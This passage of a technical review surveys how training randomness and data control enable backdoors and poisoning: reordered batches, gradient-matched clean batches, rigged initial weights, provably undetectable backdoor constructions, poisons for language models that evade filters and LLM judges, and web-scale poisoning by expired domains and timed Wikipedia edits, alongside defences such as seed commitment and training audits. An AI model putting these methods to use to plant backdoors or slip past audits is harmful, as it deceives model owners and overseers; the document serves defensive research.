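Finding the order that maximises the last term would take too much computing, so Shumailov and colleagues sorted the data by loss instead. Their black-box attacker can't see the victim's weights, so they train a surrogate on the same batches as the victim. The attacker only watches during the first epoch, then rearranges the data, for example from the lowest surrogate loss to the highest. They can move whole batches (reordering) or move individual examples between batches (reshuffling), in which case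 one batch may contain only easy examples and another only hard ones.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained normally with batches of 32 images reached 90.5% test accuracy. Reordering reduced this to 78–80%. With reshuffling, the model's best accuracy was 26–31%, which it reached in the first epoch, before the attack had begun. Its accuracy then stayed close to that of random guessing.

In those reordering runs, the attacker kept reusing the data from the first epoch. When the attacker instead used newly sampled data in every epoch, reordering lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, so most of the damage seems to come from repeating the same stored batches rather than from their order. Reshuffling did not depend on repetition in the same way, and one version still cut accuracy to between 24% and 35% with newly sampled data, depending on the batch size.

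A brief attack can also slow training. Shumailov and colleagues reordered the batches only in the tenth epoch, then returned to a random order. The victim was still about three percentage points behind at epoch 100.

### Imitating a poison with clean examples

Control over the data order can also plant a backdoor. A training step depends on a batch only through its gradient, so two batches with the same gradient have the same effect on the weights, whatever images they contain. The attacker prepares a batch P of images that carry the trigger and the attacker's label, but never gives it to the victim. Instead, the attacker looks for a batch X of clean, correctly labelled images that minimises

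‖∇L(X; θₜ) − ∇L(P; θₜ)‖²

where θₜ stands for the victim's current weights.

Suppose a model has two weights and the poisoned batch has the gradient (2, −1). Three clean images have the gradients (1, 0), (3, −2) and (−1, 2). The first two average to (2, −1), so training on them as a batch changes the weights exactly as the poisoned batch would. With a real network, the match is approximate. Shumailov and colleagues drew 300 random candidate batches and used the closest one. They also kept some ordinary images in each batch so that the model continued to learn its normal task.

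Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching uses the same idea, but the attacker must choose the poisons before training begins. An attacker inside the training pipeline picks each batch when it is needed. If this attacker can also read the victim's weights, it has no uncertainty about the seed to overcome.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the attack on VGG16 networks that had trained normally on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's label. Without an attack the rate was about 10%, and with real poisoned images it was over 99%.

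| Trigger | What the attacker uses | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-like pattern | the victim's weights | 91% | 77% | 69% |
| Flag-like pattern | a surrogate | 56% | 49% | 68% |
| Nine white lines | the victim's weights | 34% | 25% | 22% |
| Nine white lines | a surrogate | 18% | 17% | 16% |

Most models needed only three to five of these batches, and accuracy on normal images stayed close to that of the unattacked models. But the attack's success depends heavily on the trigger. The paper's summary gives 91% for an attacker with access to the weights and 68% for one without. Both figures are for the flag-like pattern, at different batch sizes. When the trigger was white lines and the attacker used a surrogate model, the trigger barely worked. Results for the flag-like pattern also had standard deviations of 13 to 23 percentage points across target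 classes. Shumailov and colleagues think the method mainly controls what the model does on images far from its training data, which would favour a trigger that covers the whole picture.

### Harmful initial weights

*On the Security Relevance of Initial Weights in Deep Neural Networks* (Grosse, Trost and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can sabotage training by rearranging the initial weights. The attack exploits ReLUs, common network units that output zero when their total input is negative. A ReLU that receives a negative total for every training example always outputs zero, so its weights get no gradient and it never learns. An attacker can disable much of a layer from the start by grouping the weights so that many of its ReLUs receive only negative totals.

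The attacker doesn't need to know the training data. Rearranging the initial weights was enough to limit accuracy on MNIST to about 50% or to double the training time. Rearranging doesn't change the values themselves, so a developer who only plotted their distribution would notice nothing unusual.

The remedy is to shuffle the initial weights within each layer before training, which preserves their distribution but destroys the attacker's arrangement. A victim who can do this could also draw new weights. Neither option helps someone who receives a finished model, because either would destroy what the model has learned.

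### A backdoor in random features

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can put a hidden backdoor in a model while using the client's own data and the agreed training method. The model is still accurate, so it lacks the poor performance that makes sabotaged training easy to notice. In their example, a company that a bank pays to train a loan-approval model could sell applicants a small change to their details that gets any application approved.

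The proof concerns a simple kind of network that uses random Fourier features. For an input x, the network computes

sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

The trainer draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution and the offsets bᵢ at random, then keeps both fixed and trains only the output weights wᵢ.

A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector k, the backdoor key, and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is very close to a half-integer such as 2.5 or −0.5. Adding k to an input shifts the argument of every cosine by half a turn, plus some whole turns that have no effect, which reverses the sign of every feature. For example, a feature with the value cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81 becomes cos(2π × 2.6) = −0.81. The weighted sum of the features therefore changes sign too, and the network gives the opposite answer. This works for any output weights, so the trainer can plant the backdoor without knowing how training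 will set them.

### What undetectable means

Suppose an auditor receives either an honest model or a backdoored one, chosen by a fair coin toss. The auditor can see every weight, the training data and even the random numbers that the trainer claims to have used. Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor white-box undetectable because no efficient test can identify the model correctly with probability more than negligibly above one half. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. An auditor with unlimited computing power could search for the key.

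This guarantee relies on the hardness of a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). The problem is to tell two kinds of data apart. Both consist of pairs (y, z) in which y is a vector of normally distributed numbers. In one kind, z is a random number between 0 and 1. In the other,

z = γ(y · s) + e, keeping only the fractional part

where s is a secret direction, γ a scale factor and e a little noise. Earlier work proved that an efficient method for this would also solve problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers assumes that those problems are hard.

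The backdoored gᵢ have a related structure, called Gaussian pancakes. They lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the secret direction and look normal in other directions. Anyone who knew the secret direction would see the layers immediately, but the direction is hard to find. Standard detection methods that look for directions of unusual variation would fail unless they could also solve CLWE. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, that relies on a different assumption, namely that sparse patterns are hard to find in noisy data.

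The proof does not cover the usual way of training deep networks, which updates every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in the initial weights could survive such training. They proved that another type of backdoor can survive any amount of further gradient descent, but it adds a signature-checking circuit to the network, which an auditor might find by inspecting the weights.

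The key is also easy to steal because it is the same for every input. Anyone who obtains one input with and without the key can subtract one version from the other to recover the key and reuse it.

### An implementation with measured limits

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built this backdoor with two ordinary Python libraries for numerical computing (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026). Their main model had 64 input values and 1,200 features, and the key changed ten of those input values. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate on normal inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean one.

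At first, adding the key changed the model's answer 86.9% of the time, although in theory it should almost always do so. The rate was low because the program's tolerance let gᵢ · k differ from a half-integer by up to 0.1, which can shift a cosine's phase by up to 36 degrees from its intended value. Tightening the tolerance to 0.001 reduced the maximum phase error to 0.36 degrees and raised the success rate to at least 99.8%.

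A random fake key also changed the answer 49% of the time. An attacker who can query the model but lacks the real key could therefore expect to succeed in about two attempts. At this size, the real key's main advantage is that it works reliably on the first try.

Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests on the weights and outputs, and none distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one at the usual 5% level. To check that the output tests were sensitive enough, the team compared two clean models and again found no difference. That comparison only measures false alarms, so a better check would be to run the tests on a crude backdoor that they should detect.

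None of the models had more than 128 inputs, and Collins and colleagues don't claim that CLWE is hard at such sizes. Hardness proofs describe what happens as a problem grows, and reveal little about small cases. The experiments also didn't test an auditor who adapts each query to earlier answers, or further training of the model. If the victim keeps logs, repeated use of the same key could also expose the attacker.

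### Backdoors that even unlimited computing can hardly detect

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended this approach to deep networks and strengthened the guarantee. They also pointed out that in Goldwasser and colleagues' CLWE construction, an outsider can efficiently find better adversarial inputs than the key provides.

Their theorem covers networks that meet three conditions:

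1. The first layer multiplies the n input values by a random normal matrix A with m rows, where m is much smaller than n. Training never changes A.
2. The remaining layers can neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. If the outputs of the first layer are far apart, the final outputs can't be very close.
3. The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values.

The trainer picks a key z, a list of n random +1s and −1s, and generates A so that Az is almost zero. The trainer carries out the rest of training honestly. Adding z to any input x hardly changes the output, because A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

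The trainer can generate each row by drawing numbers from a normal distribution and correcting them slightly. Suppose z is (1, −1, 1, 1) and the draw is (0.5, 1.2, −0.3, 0.8), so their dot product is −0.2. Adding 0.0525 times z changes the row to (0.5525, 1.1475, −0.2475, 0.8525) and the dot product to 0.01. With hundreds of inputs, the correction to each number is usually much smaller.

This backdoor makes the model treat two different inputs as almost identical, rather than reversing a label, which could cause a false match in a system that compares faces or documents. The second condition ensures that any such pair comes from the first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues can then show that an outsider who could find such a pair efficiently could also solve hard lattice problems.

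Goldwasser and colleagues therefore need the hardness assumption to hide the backdoor, while Bogdanov and colleagues need it only to stop other people from finding equally close pairs. The second backdoor stays hidden even from an auditor with unlimited computing power, because an honestly generated random matrix A already has many vectors z for which Az is very small, although nobody can find them efficiently. Planting one more barely changes the distribution of matrices.

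The auditor's best possible advantage is of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. This goes to zero if the input grows faster than the first layer, but it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a simple test that achieves this advantage. The correction nearly fixes each row in one direction, which slightly reduces its variation, so the auditor sums the squares of all the entries in A and checks whether the total is slightly low.

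Their demonstration used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. By the normal approximation, the sum-of-squares test would identify the model correctly about 58% of the time at this size, compared with 50% for guessing. The theorem also measures the backdoor's strength, which is how much closer the key holder can bring two outputs than an efficient outsider can. Apart from constants and a factor for the later layers, the guaranteed strength is

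2^(n/m) / √(nm)

This value is about 10²⁷ for n = 10,000 and m = 100 but only 0.02 for the demonstration, and there is no guarantee when it is below 1.

Experiments suggest the real strength is much greater. In tests on a single layer with n = 100 and m between 10 and 30, the planted key brought the outputs hundreds of millions of times closer together than the best of three search algorithms could. But keys this strong would not occur by chance in an honestly generated matrix, so the statistical guarantee no longer applies. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it plausible that no efficient test could detect them, but haven't proved it.

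The Fashion-MNIST network turned pictures into lists of features, and a simple classifier trained on those features was about 89% accurate. Bogdanov and colleagues kept the classifier separate from the network because a final layer with only ten outputs would violate the second condition. Most image classifiers end in such a layer, and most training also updates the first layer, so the theorem does not apply to them.

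### Letting someone else draw the seed

If inspecting the finished model can't reveal a backdoor, the client has to control how the randomness is generated. A cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed program on the agreed data is not enough, because in both constructions the trainer does that, using random numbers that it sampled dishonestly. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The client can supply the randomness, the trainer can prove that it sampled the randomness correctly, or a group of servers can generate it together, as long as at least one is honest.

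Two parties who distrust each other can choose a seed together using a commitment, such as a published hash of a secret number. Suppose the trainer commits to 1011 and the client then announces 0110. The trainer reveals 1011, and they combine the two numbers digit by digit, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match, to get 1101. As long as one of them picked at random, every result was equally likely. Real seeds would be much longer, so that nobody could recover the secret number from its hash by trying every possibility. The parties also need a rule for what happens if the trainer dislikes the result and refuses to reveal the number.

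The trainer must commit to the dataset before anyone draws the seed. Otherwise, anyone who learned the seed early would know the training randomness while the dataset could still be changed. The program must then use an agreed pseudorandom generator to derive all the initial weights and the data order from that seed. The generator must also be sound, so Prabhu and colleagues' audit of machine-learning libraries is relevant here.

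Together, these steps rule out the two hidden-key constructions, Grosse and colleagues' rearranged weights, and any data order that the trainer picks to cause harm. The attacker then doesn't know the training randomness, but a poison that works for most seeds, such as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, would be as effective as before.

### Deriving the seed from the dataset

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a version that needs no second party during training. The trainer hashes every example, joins the hashes to a 32-bit number of the trainer's choice, and hashes the result:

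seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r )

Here H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples and r is the trainer's number. The seed determines the initial weights and the data order. Changing one bit of an example produces an unrelated seed, so a trainer who adjusts the data to suit a particular order gets a different order.

Honest developers can vary the number r to repeat an experiment with different seeds, but a dishonest developer can use it to make about 4.3 billion attempts. That is far too few to produce Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor by luck. In Collins and colleagues' first set-up, an honest row falls close enough to a half-integer about one time in five, so for a given key, all 1,200 rows would do so less than once in 10⁸⁰⁰ draws.

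Trying many seeds is more useful for modest goals. If clean training misclassifies a certain image in 1% of runs, a dishonest trainer would need about 100 full training runs on average to find a seed that produces this error. Having an outside party draw the seed once, after the commitment, prevents this search.

### Checking the training record

A correct seed helps only if the trainer uses it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs, describes how a verifier can rerun training from one saved checkpoint and see whether the result matches the next. This check relies on training being almost deterministic once the seed is fixed.

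Choi and colleagues added a test that takes less computing, for the stretches of training that the verifier doesn't repeat. For a short time after training on an example, a model fits it unusually well. The verifier subtracts the model's loss on each example from its average loss on held-out data. This difference should jump at the first checkpoint after the trainer says the model used that example. They tested this mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Testing 1% of the data took about 1.3% as much computing as the training.

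| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the initial weights and data order from the seed | values the trainer picked by hand | a trainer who declared the right order but used another |
| Testing for recently used examples | invented checkpoints, omitted data, examples used in the wrong stretch | undeclared extra data, and the order within a stretch |
| Repeating a stretch of training | undeclared data in that stretch, even when it adds only 5% | changes in stretches that nobody repeats, or too small to separate from hardware noise |

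Shumailov and colleagues' backdoor could pass these checks. It needs only a few batches, which could all fall within one 1,000-step stretch, where the low-compute test doesn't check the order. The GPT-2 run had 18 stretches, so a verifier who repeated two at random would have an 11% chance of including the one with those batches. Even if the verifier repeated that stretch, the difference might be within the tolerance for hardware noise. Exact replay, which Donaghy and colleagues achieved for their language model, would remove the need for a tolerance.

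Choi and colleagues describe their tests as a starting point without proven guarantees, and say the tests can't yet detect backdoors or small amounts of added data. A trainer could also make small changes to the weights directly. The seed scheme doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the data doesn't exist before training starts, so the trainer can't commit to it. The verifier also needs access to the training data, code and weights, which many companies would refuse to share.

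## Tests of filtering, detection and retraining defences

Most defences against poisoning come without a certificate, so researchers test them by poisoning a dataset, applying the defence and measuring how often the attack still works. The result can depend on the random seed of the victim's final training run. Many defences also train a model to find the poison, and what they find may depend on that model's seed. An attacker who doesn't know these seeds can still run the same defence with other seeds and keep the poisons that get through most often.

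### Outliers in feature space

Spectral Signatures, which Tran and colleagues published in 2018, uses the features of a trained network to look for poisoned examples. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, collects the features of every example in one class and finds the direction in which they vary most. The defender then deletes the examples furthest from the class average in that direction and trains a new network on the rest.

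Suppose 5% of a class is poisoned, and the trigger shifts the poisons' features by 10 units in a direction where clean examples hardly vary. The shift produces a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75 in that direction. If the clean examples' largest variance in any direction is 1, the method picks the trigger's direction and the poisons stand out. A shift of only 3 units produces a variance of 0.43, so the method picks a direction unrelated to the trigger and deletes clean examples.

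An attacker can aim for this smaller shift. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) tests attacks designed to evade Spectral Signatures and three similar defences. It measures the shares of poisons and clean examples that each defence removes, and the attack's success on a model retrained on the cleaned data.

The attack's success rate after retraining is the most important measure of a filter, because a filter can remove most of the poisoned examples and still fail. In a single-seed test, Lelle found that 10 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 1.7%, while 25 and 50 both gave 100%. A filter that catches 60% of the poisoned examples would therefore stop an attack that uses 25, leaving 10, but not one that uses 125, leaving 50. If about 20 remain, the result depends heavily on the seed, so a single retraining run could make the same filter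 look effective or useless.

Spectral Signatures relies on a single trained network, but the seed used to train it may not matter much. In the five-seed experiments in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measures of how far the poisons stood out in feature space typically varied by only 1.4–6.9% of their average. Two other measures, which look for suspicious channels inside the network, varied by about 17%. This stability helps the attacker as well as the defender, because an attacker can train a network with any seed and see whether the poisons stand out.

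Many published tests leave out adaptive attackers, who know the defence and adjust to it. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 58% considered such an attacker. They write in their introduction that researchers almost never test this, which doesn't fit their own count. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments, in which the Spectral Signatures defence often preserved the model's accuracy but left the backdoor working.

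### Examples that a network learns too quickly

A network usually learns a trigger faster than it learns to recognise ordinary images, so a defender can look for examples whose loss falls unusually early. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, used this in a method called HARVEY, which deliberately trains a strongly backdoored network by repeatedly training on the examples with the lowest loss and unlearning the others. Examples that still have low loss on this network are probably poisoned. The defender recovers some clean examples from that group, then trains a new model on the clean data. They reported a worst-case attack success rate below 2% across six attacks.

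Their next method, from Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, keeps a coreset, a smaller set of informative examples, instead of trying to identify every poison. It measures how uncertain the network is about an example x by the entropy

H(x) = −Σ p(c|x) log p(c|x)

where p(c|x) is the probability the network gives to class c, and the sum runs over all classes. If a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.11. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is 1.03. Poisons tend to have low entropy from early in training.

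Entropy from a single epoch was unreliable. Some epochs gave an almost clean selection, but more often the selection included many poisons, especially late in training, when predictions on clean images are also confident. Zhao and Wressnegger therefore rescale the entropies to between 0 and 1 in each epoch and average them over 40 epochs. During these epochs, they also train briefly on the high-entropy examples with softened labels, which keeps their entropy high and widens the gap between them and the poisons. They then train a new model on the examples with the highest averages, about 55% of the data.

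Averaging over epochs removes some of the noise within a run, but all 40 epochs share the same initial weights. To test whether the method works with other seeds, Zhao and Wressnegger ran every CIFAR-10 test five times. The table compares their method with HARVEY and with CBD, an older defence that suppresses the backdoor during training. It gives the average attack success rate and the standard deviation between runs, with 5% of the data poisoned. The Low Frequency attack uses a trigger without conspicuous fine detail, and Adaptive Blend keeps the poisons' features close to those of clean images.

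| Attack | CBD | HARVEY | Cumulative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 20.2% ± 42.3 | 1.1% ± 0.4 | 1.0% ± 0.2 |
| WaNet | 48.2% ± 42.7 | 1.8% ± 0.9 | 0.9% ± 0.2 |
| Low Frequency | 69.4% ± 27.2 | 39.6% ± 51.0 | 3.0% ± 0.6 |
| Adaptive Blend | 60.4% ± 7.9 | 75.4% ± 3.9 | 5.7% ± 1.6 |

The standard deviations are large enough that we can infer what happened in individual runs. Against HARVEY, the Low Frequency attack's success rate averaged 39.6% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 51.0. Because a success rate must be between 0 and 100%, this is possible only if two runs were above 80% and three were below 20%. HARVEY therefore stopped the attack on three seeds and failed badly on two. By the same reasoning, BadNets succeeded more than 90% of the time in one of CBD's five runs and less than 10% of the time in the other four. A researcher who tested CBD on only one of these seeds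 would have had a four in five chance of reporting that it worked well.

HARVEY's failure against Adaptive Blend, by contrast, hardly varied between seeds. An attacker can rely on such a failure without knowing anything about the victim's randomness. The 2025 tests had included neither of the two attacks that defeated HARVEY.

Running the cumulative-entropy defence on CIFAR-10 takes about 1.4 hours on one graphics card, so an attacker could rehearse against it with 20 seeds in a little over a day. Zhao and Wressnegger tested several attackers who knew the defence. One trained a network on clean data and put triggers only on the images that the network was most uncertain about. This raised Adaptive Blend's success rate after the defence from 5.7% to 11.7%, and WaNet's from 0.9% to 6.4%. Another began with half of the dataset poisoned, then repeatedly retrained the network and restored the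 images it learned fastest. After ten rounds, WaNet succeeded only 2.4% of the time.

The most effective of these attackers gave random labels to half of the poisoned images, which made the trigger harder to learn. For IAB, an attack whose trigger changes from image to image, this reduced the success rate on an undefended model to 71% but raised the rate after the defence from 1.2% to 30%. Zhao and Wressnegger describe this as a trade-off for the attacker, which an attacker who expects the defence would accept. None of these attackers ran the complete defence on many seeds and kept the poisons that survived most often, so the results may understate what rehearsal can achieve.

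### Repairing and auditing a trained model

A defender who receives a finished model can try to remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) first fine-tunes a copy of the model on a small set of clean images. It then fine-tunes the original on the same images while pushing its internal activity to match the copy's. This weakens responses that aren't needed for clean images, including the response to a trigger.

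In Abad and colleagues' experiments, NAD gave the best overall results on CIFAR-100. Convolutional networks kept accuracy between the mid-60s and mid-70s, and average attack success was about 25%. On ImageNet, however, NAD severely reduced accuracy. Only Metasift, which filters the data before training, kept accuracy high and attack success low on that dataset.

Repair methods need testing with different seeds for both the original training and the repair, since both are random. Published comparisons may vary neither. Zhao and Wressnegger compared their coreset method with two repair methods, ANP and SAU, on four attacks. Attack success after repair was between 0.5% and 4.4%, but they gave no standard deviations for the repair methods. Such results could hide an occasional complete failure, like the one CBD had against BadNets. An attacker can test whether a backdoor survives repair by repairing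 their own backdoored models, although the defender may use different clean images.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) checks whether instruction-tuned language models are poisoned by generating text from them, so its results can vary with the random seed used for generation. With three different seeds, its detector caught 64, 63 and 61 of 108 poisoned models, and the complete method switched between a correct and an incorrect result on 14 individual models. Among 30 clean models, the only false alarm came from the same model each time. In this test, a defender could therefore have run the detector three times and investigated every alarm without adding false ones. All three runs used the same trained models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the detector would catch a model retrained on the same poison.

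### Filtering text before training

Text filters usually inspect the data before the victim trains on it, so their results don't depend on the victim's seed. An attacker who has the filter and its settings can run it on candidate poisons and see which ones it removes.

Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, in *Insider Training*, tested three filters on poisoned data meant to make a language model favour turkeys or the United Kingdom:

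- A language model looks for suspicious themes in the whole dataset, then flags individual examples that match them.
- A word-frequency filter flags examples containing words that are unusually common compared with a trusted dataset.
- A semantic filter flags examples whose meaning is closer to other suspect examples than to trusted ones.

The semantic filter caught 68% of the turkey prompts in one attack while wrongly flagging 1% of clean examples. It caught only 6% of the handmade prompts about the United Kingdom. The word-frequency filter was hard to calibrate. On a clean dataset for teaching models to refuse harmful requests, a setting meant to give a 10% false alarm rate flagged 77.6% of examples.

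Subtler poison can pass all such filters. In their phantom-transfer experiments, Draganov and colleagues found that a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge each caught every example of a conventional backdoor with a conspicuous trigger word. The same two defences each caught at most 6% of the phantom-transfer poison, even when the judge received a full description of the attack. The team also tried Spectral Signatures with features from a public text-embedding model. After this filtering, GPT-4.1 Mini named Catholicism 72% of the time and Reagan 78% of the time. Deleting a random tenth of the data instead gave 66% and 78%. Because the embedding model was public and fixed, an attacker could have reproduced its features exactly.

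Having another model paraphrase every answer worked better in some cases. It reduced mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%, but mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. Paraphrasing is unlikely to strengthen the poison, so the rise suggests that chance can produce large differences between these runs.

### When the attack would have failed anyway

A defence can look effective when the attack actually failed for another reason. This probably happened in *Insider Training* with an attack that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its answers. The attack gave higher scores to answers that praised the target. Filtering the data seemed to weaken it, but deleting 10% of the examples at random weakened the United Kingdom version about as much. Random deletion shouldn't matter, because it leaves the poisoned share of the data almost unchanged.

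The individual results also suggest chance. The language-model judge and the semantic filter removed almost the same share of the handmade United Kingdom poison, 7% and 6%. Yet the model preferred the United Kingdom in 14% of comparisons after filtering by the judge and 37% after the semantic filter. Draganov and colleagues conclude that they can't rule out randomness in training as the reason the attacks failed.

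The same problem arises when an attacker fits poisons to one surrogate model. Suppose a poison always works on that surrogate, but works on only 30% of newly trained models without a defence and 25% with one. A paper that compares the surrogate with the defended models will report a fall from 100% to 25%, although 70 of those 75 percentage points come from the change of seed. To measure the defence's effect, researchers have to retrain many models on the same poisoned data, both with and without the defence.

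Even this comparison can overstate how well a defence works if the attacker has not prepared for the defence. Augmentation seemed to work against Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching until the attacker simulated it while making the poisons. In a fair test, the attacker therefore needs to build the poisons against the defence using several seeds, and the evaluation needs to use new ones.

### Retraining with new seeds and voting

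If a poison works on some seeds and fails on others, the victim could train several models on the same data and let them vote. Suppose there are two possible answers and the poison succeeds in each run independently with probability p. With five models, the attacker needs at least three successes, which happens with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.3, the three terms are 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002, so the poison wins about 16% of votes.

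| Success rate in one run | Wins a vote of 5 models | Wins a vote of 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | less than 0.001% |
| 30% | 16% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 90% | 99% | more than 99.999% |

Voting helps the victim only when the retraining success rate is below one half. Above one half, voting helps the attacker, and adding models increases the attacker's advantage. With more than two possible answers, the attacker may win with fewer than half of the votes, because the models on which the poison fails can disagree with each other.

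The effect of voting depends on the attack's success rate for a particular poison and target. An attack with an average success rate of 30% might work every time on three targets out of ten and never on the others, and voting would then change nothing. More than half of the attacks in Xu and colleagues' study worked on all eight victims, and voting would rarely have stopped those.

Certified votes limit the attacker's influence because, as Goldblum and colleagues point out, each model uses only a subset of the data. Retraining on the full dataset exposes every model to every poisoned example, and randomness alone does not limit their influence. This may also be why dropout gave no protection in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

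The victim could also treat disagreement between the models as a warning. A poison that succeeds in 30% of training runs will split five models 83% of the time. But clean models disagree too, as Summers and Dinneen found, so a split vote is weak evidence of poisoning. Agreement doesn't rule out poisoning either, because every run may have learned the backdoor, as with BadNets.

### Keeping the defence secret

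Keeping a filter secret makes it much harder for attackers to test poisons against it before publishing them. If each poison has a 10% chance of passing the filter, an attacker who can test 20 independent designs has an 88% chance of finding at least one that passes, while an attacker who has to publish the first design has a 10% chance. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a preliminary research note, suggests that AI companies restrict access to information about their filtering algorithms if experiments show that attackers can defeat the algorithms by repeated trials.

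If a company keeps its filter secret, outsiders can't check whether it works. Abad and colleagues recommend that every paper on a backdoor attack or defence publish its code, as about 80% of the defence papers they reviewed had done. Their own experiments included only defences with public code. Secrecy is also weak protection against employees and compromised AI systems, which Forethought includes among possible attackers. If an insider leaks the filter, the attacker can test attacks against it, and the company may not know that it needs a new one.

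A secret seed is easier to replace than a secret filter. The defender can publish the method, draw a new seed after fixing the dataset, and reveal the seed after training so that researchers can reproduce the result. The attacker then cannot adjust the poison to the seed. But this prevents only attacks tailored to one run. An attacker who knows the method can still test the poison with other seeds, and if almost every run learns the backdoor, those tests accurately predict the result on the victim's seed.

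## What attackers can learn about real training runs

A secret seed protects the victim only if the attacker can't learn it before fixing the poisoned data. How likely that is depends on the attacker's position:

| Attacker | What they control | What they can know in time | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who posts files on the web | a small share of the data | at most, a seed they can guess | private |
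| The supplier of a complete dataset | every example in it, and their number | a seed they can guess, and the data order it produces | private, or partly public if the victim keeps default settings |
| Someone who compromises a library or cloud host | the code or machine that runs the training | the seed, which they may also be able to replace | public or chosen |
| An insider | possibly the data, code and settings | the seed, which they may also be able to set | public or chosen |

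In the third row, a cloud host that only reads the seed learns it when the job starts. The data is usually in place by then, so knowing the seed helps the host only if it can still change the data.

### What an outsider can control and time

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies how an outsider could ensure that poisoned files enter a large dataset. Its first attack, split-view poisoning, exploits image datasets that consist only of web addresses and captions, so each user downloads the images separately. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset from then on. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images. The attacker can't change the captions, because they are stored in the dataset itself.

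An attacker can find out when the victim downloads the images, although the attack doesn't require it. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests they received, without serving any poison. In the logs, they could see individual users downloading a whole dataset, usually in the order of the list. Some finished in a few hours and others took weeks. An attacker could therefore learn when someone had downloaded the poison, and from which internet address. The logs don't record how the victim later filters and shuffles the images, or which seed they pick.

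The second attack, frontrunning, targets datasets built from regular snapshots of a website that anyone can edit. Editors usually remove vandalism from Wikipedia within minutes, but a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently. The snapshot program visits articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so the attacker can estimate when it will reach article i:

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

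Here t₀ is the start of the current snapshot, and the values marked "prev" come from the previous one. If the program reached an article nine hours after the last snapshot began, it should take about nine hours this time too. These predictions were usually correct to within about 30 minutes. Carlini and colleagues used the speed at which editors reverted past edits to estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. These figures ignore other obstacles, such as Wikipedia's limits on how fast users can edit and its blocks on abusive addresses.

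These attackers know what they have planted and roughly when it will enter the dataset, but they know nothing about the random choices in a later training run. To check that the poison could still work, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-and-text model on it. The attack changed the model's answer for the targeted image 60% of the time, and it made a safety filter flag a harmless image more than 90% of the time. They trained only one model, so these figures don't show how often the same poison would work after retraining. The closest evidence on that for an outside attacker comes from the AutoML tests, in which the attackers knew neither the architecture nor the seed.

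One of the proposed defences uses private randomness in data collection instead of training. If Wikipedia visited its articles in a random order over 24 hours, an attacker could no longer time an edit precisely. Since vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect, this would protect about 90% of articles, unless the attacker kept reinserting the edit. The publisher of a dataset can defend against split-view poisoning by adding a cryptographic hash of each image, so that users can reject any image that has changed. Six of the datasets now include such hashes. However, hash checks also reject images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of 2.9 million images from one older dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

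### Seeds an attacker could guess

Many developers use seeds that an outsider could guess. *Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy* (Holohan, 2023) cites counts showing that people's chosen seeds cluster on 0, 1, 42 and 1234. Research papers also often rely on a single fixed seed, as did 24 of the 85 language processing articles examined in *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022).

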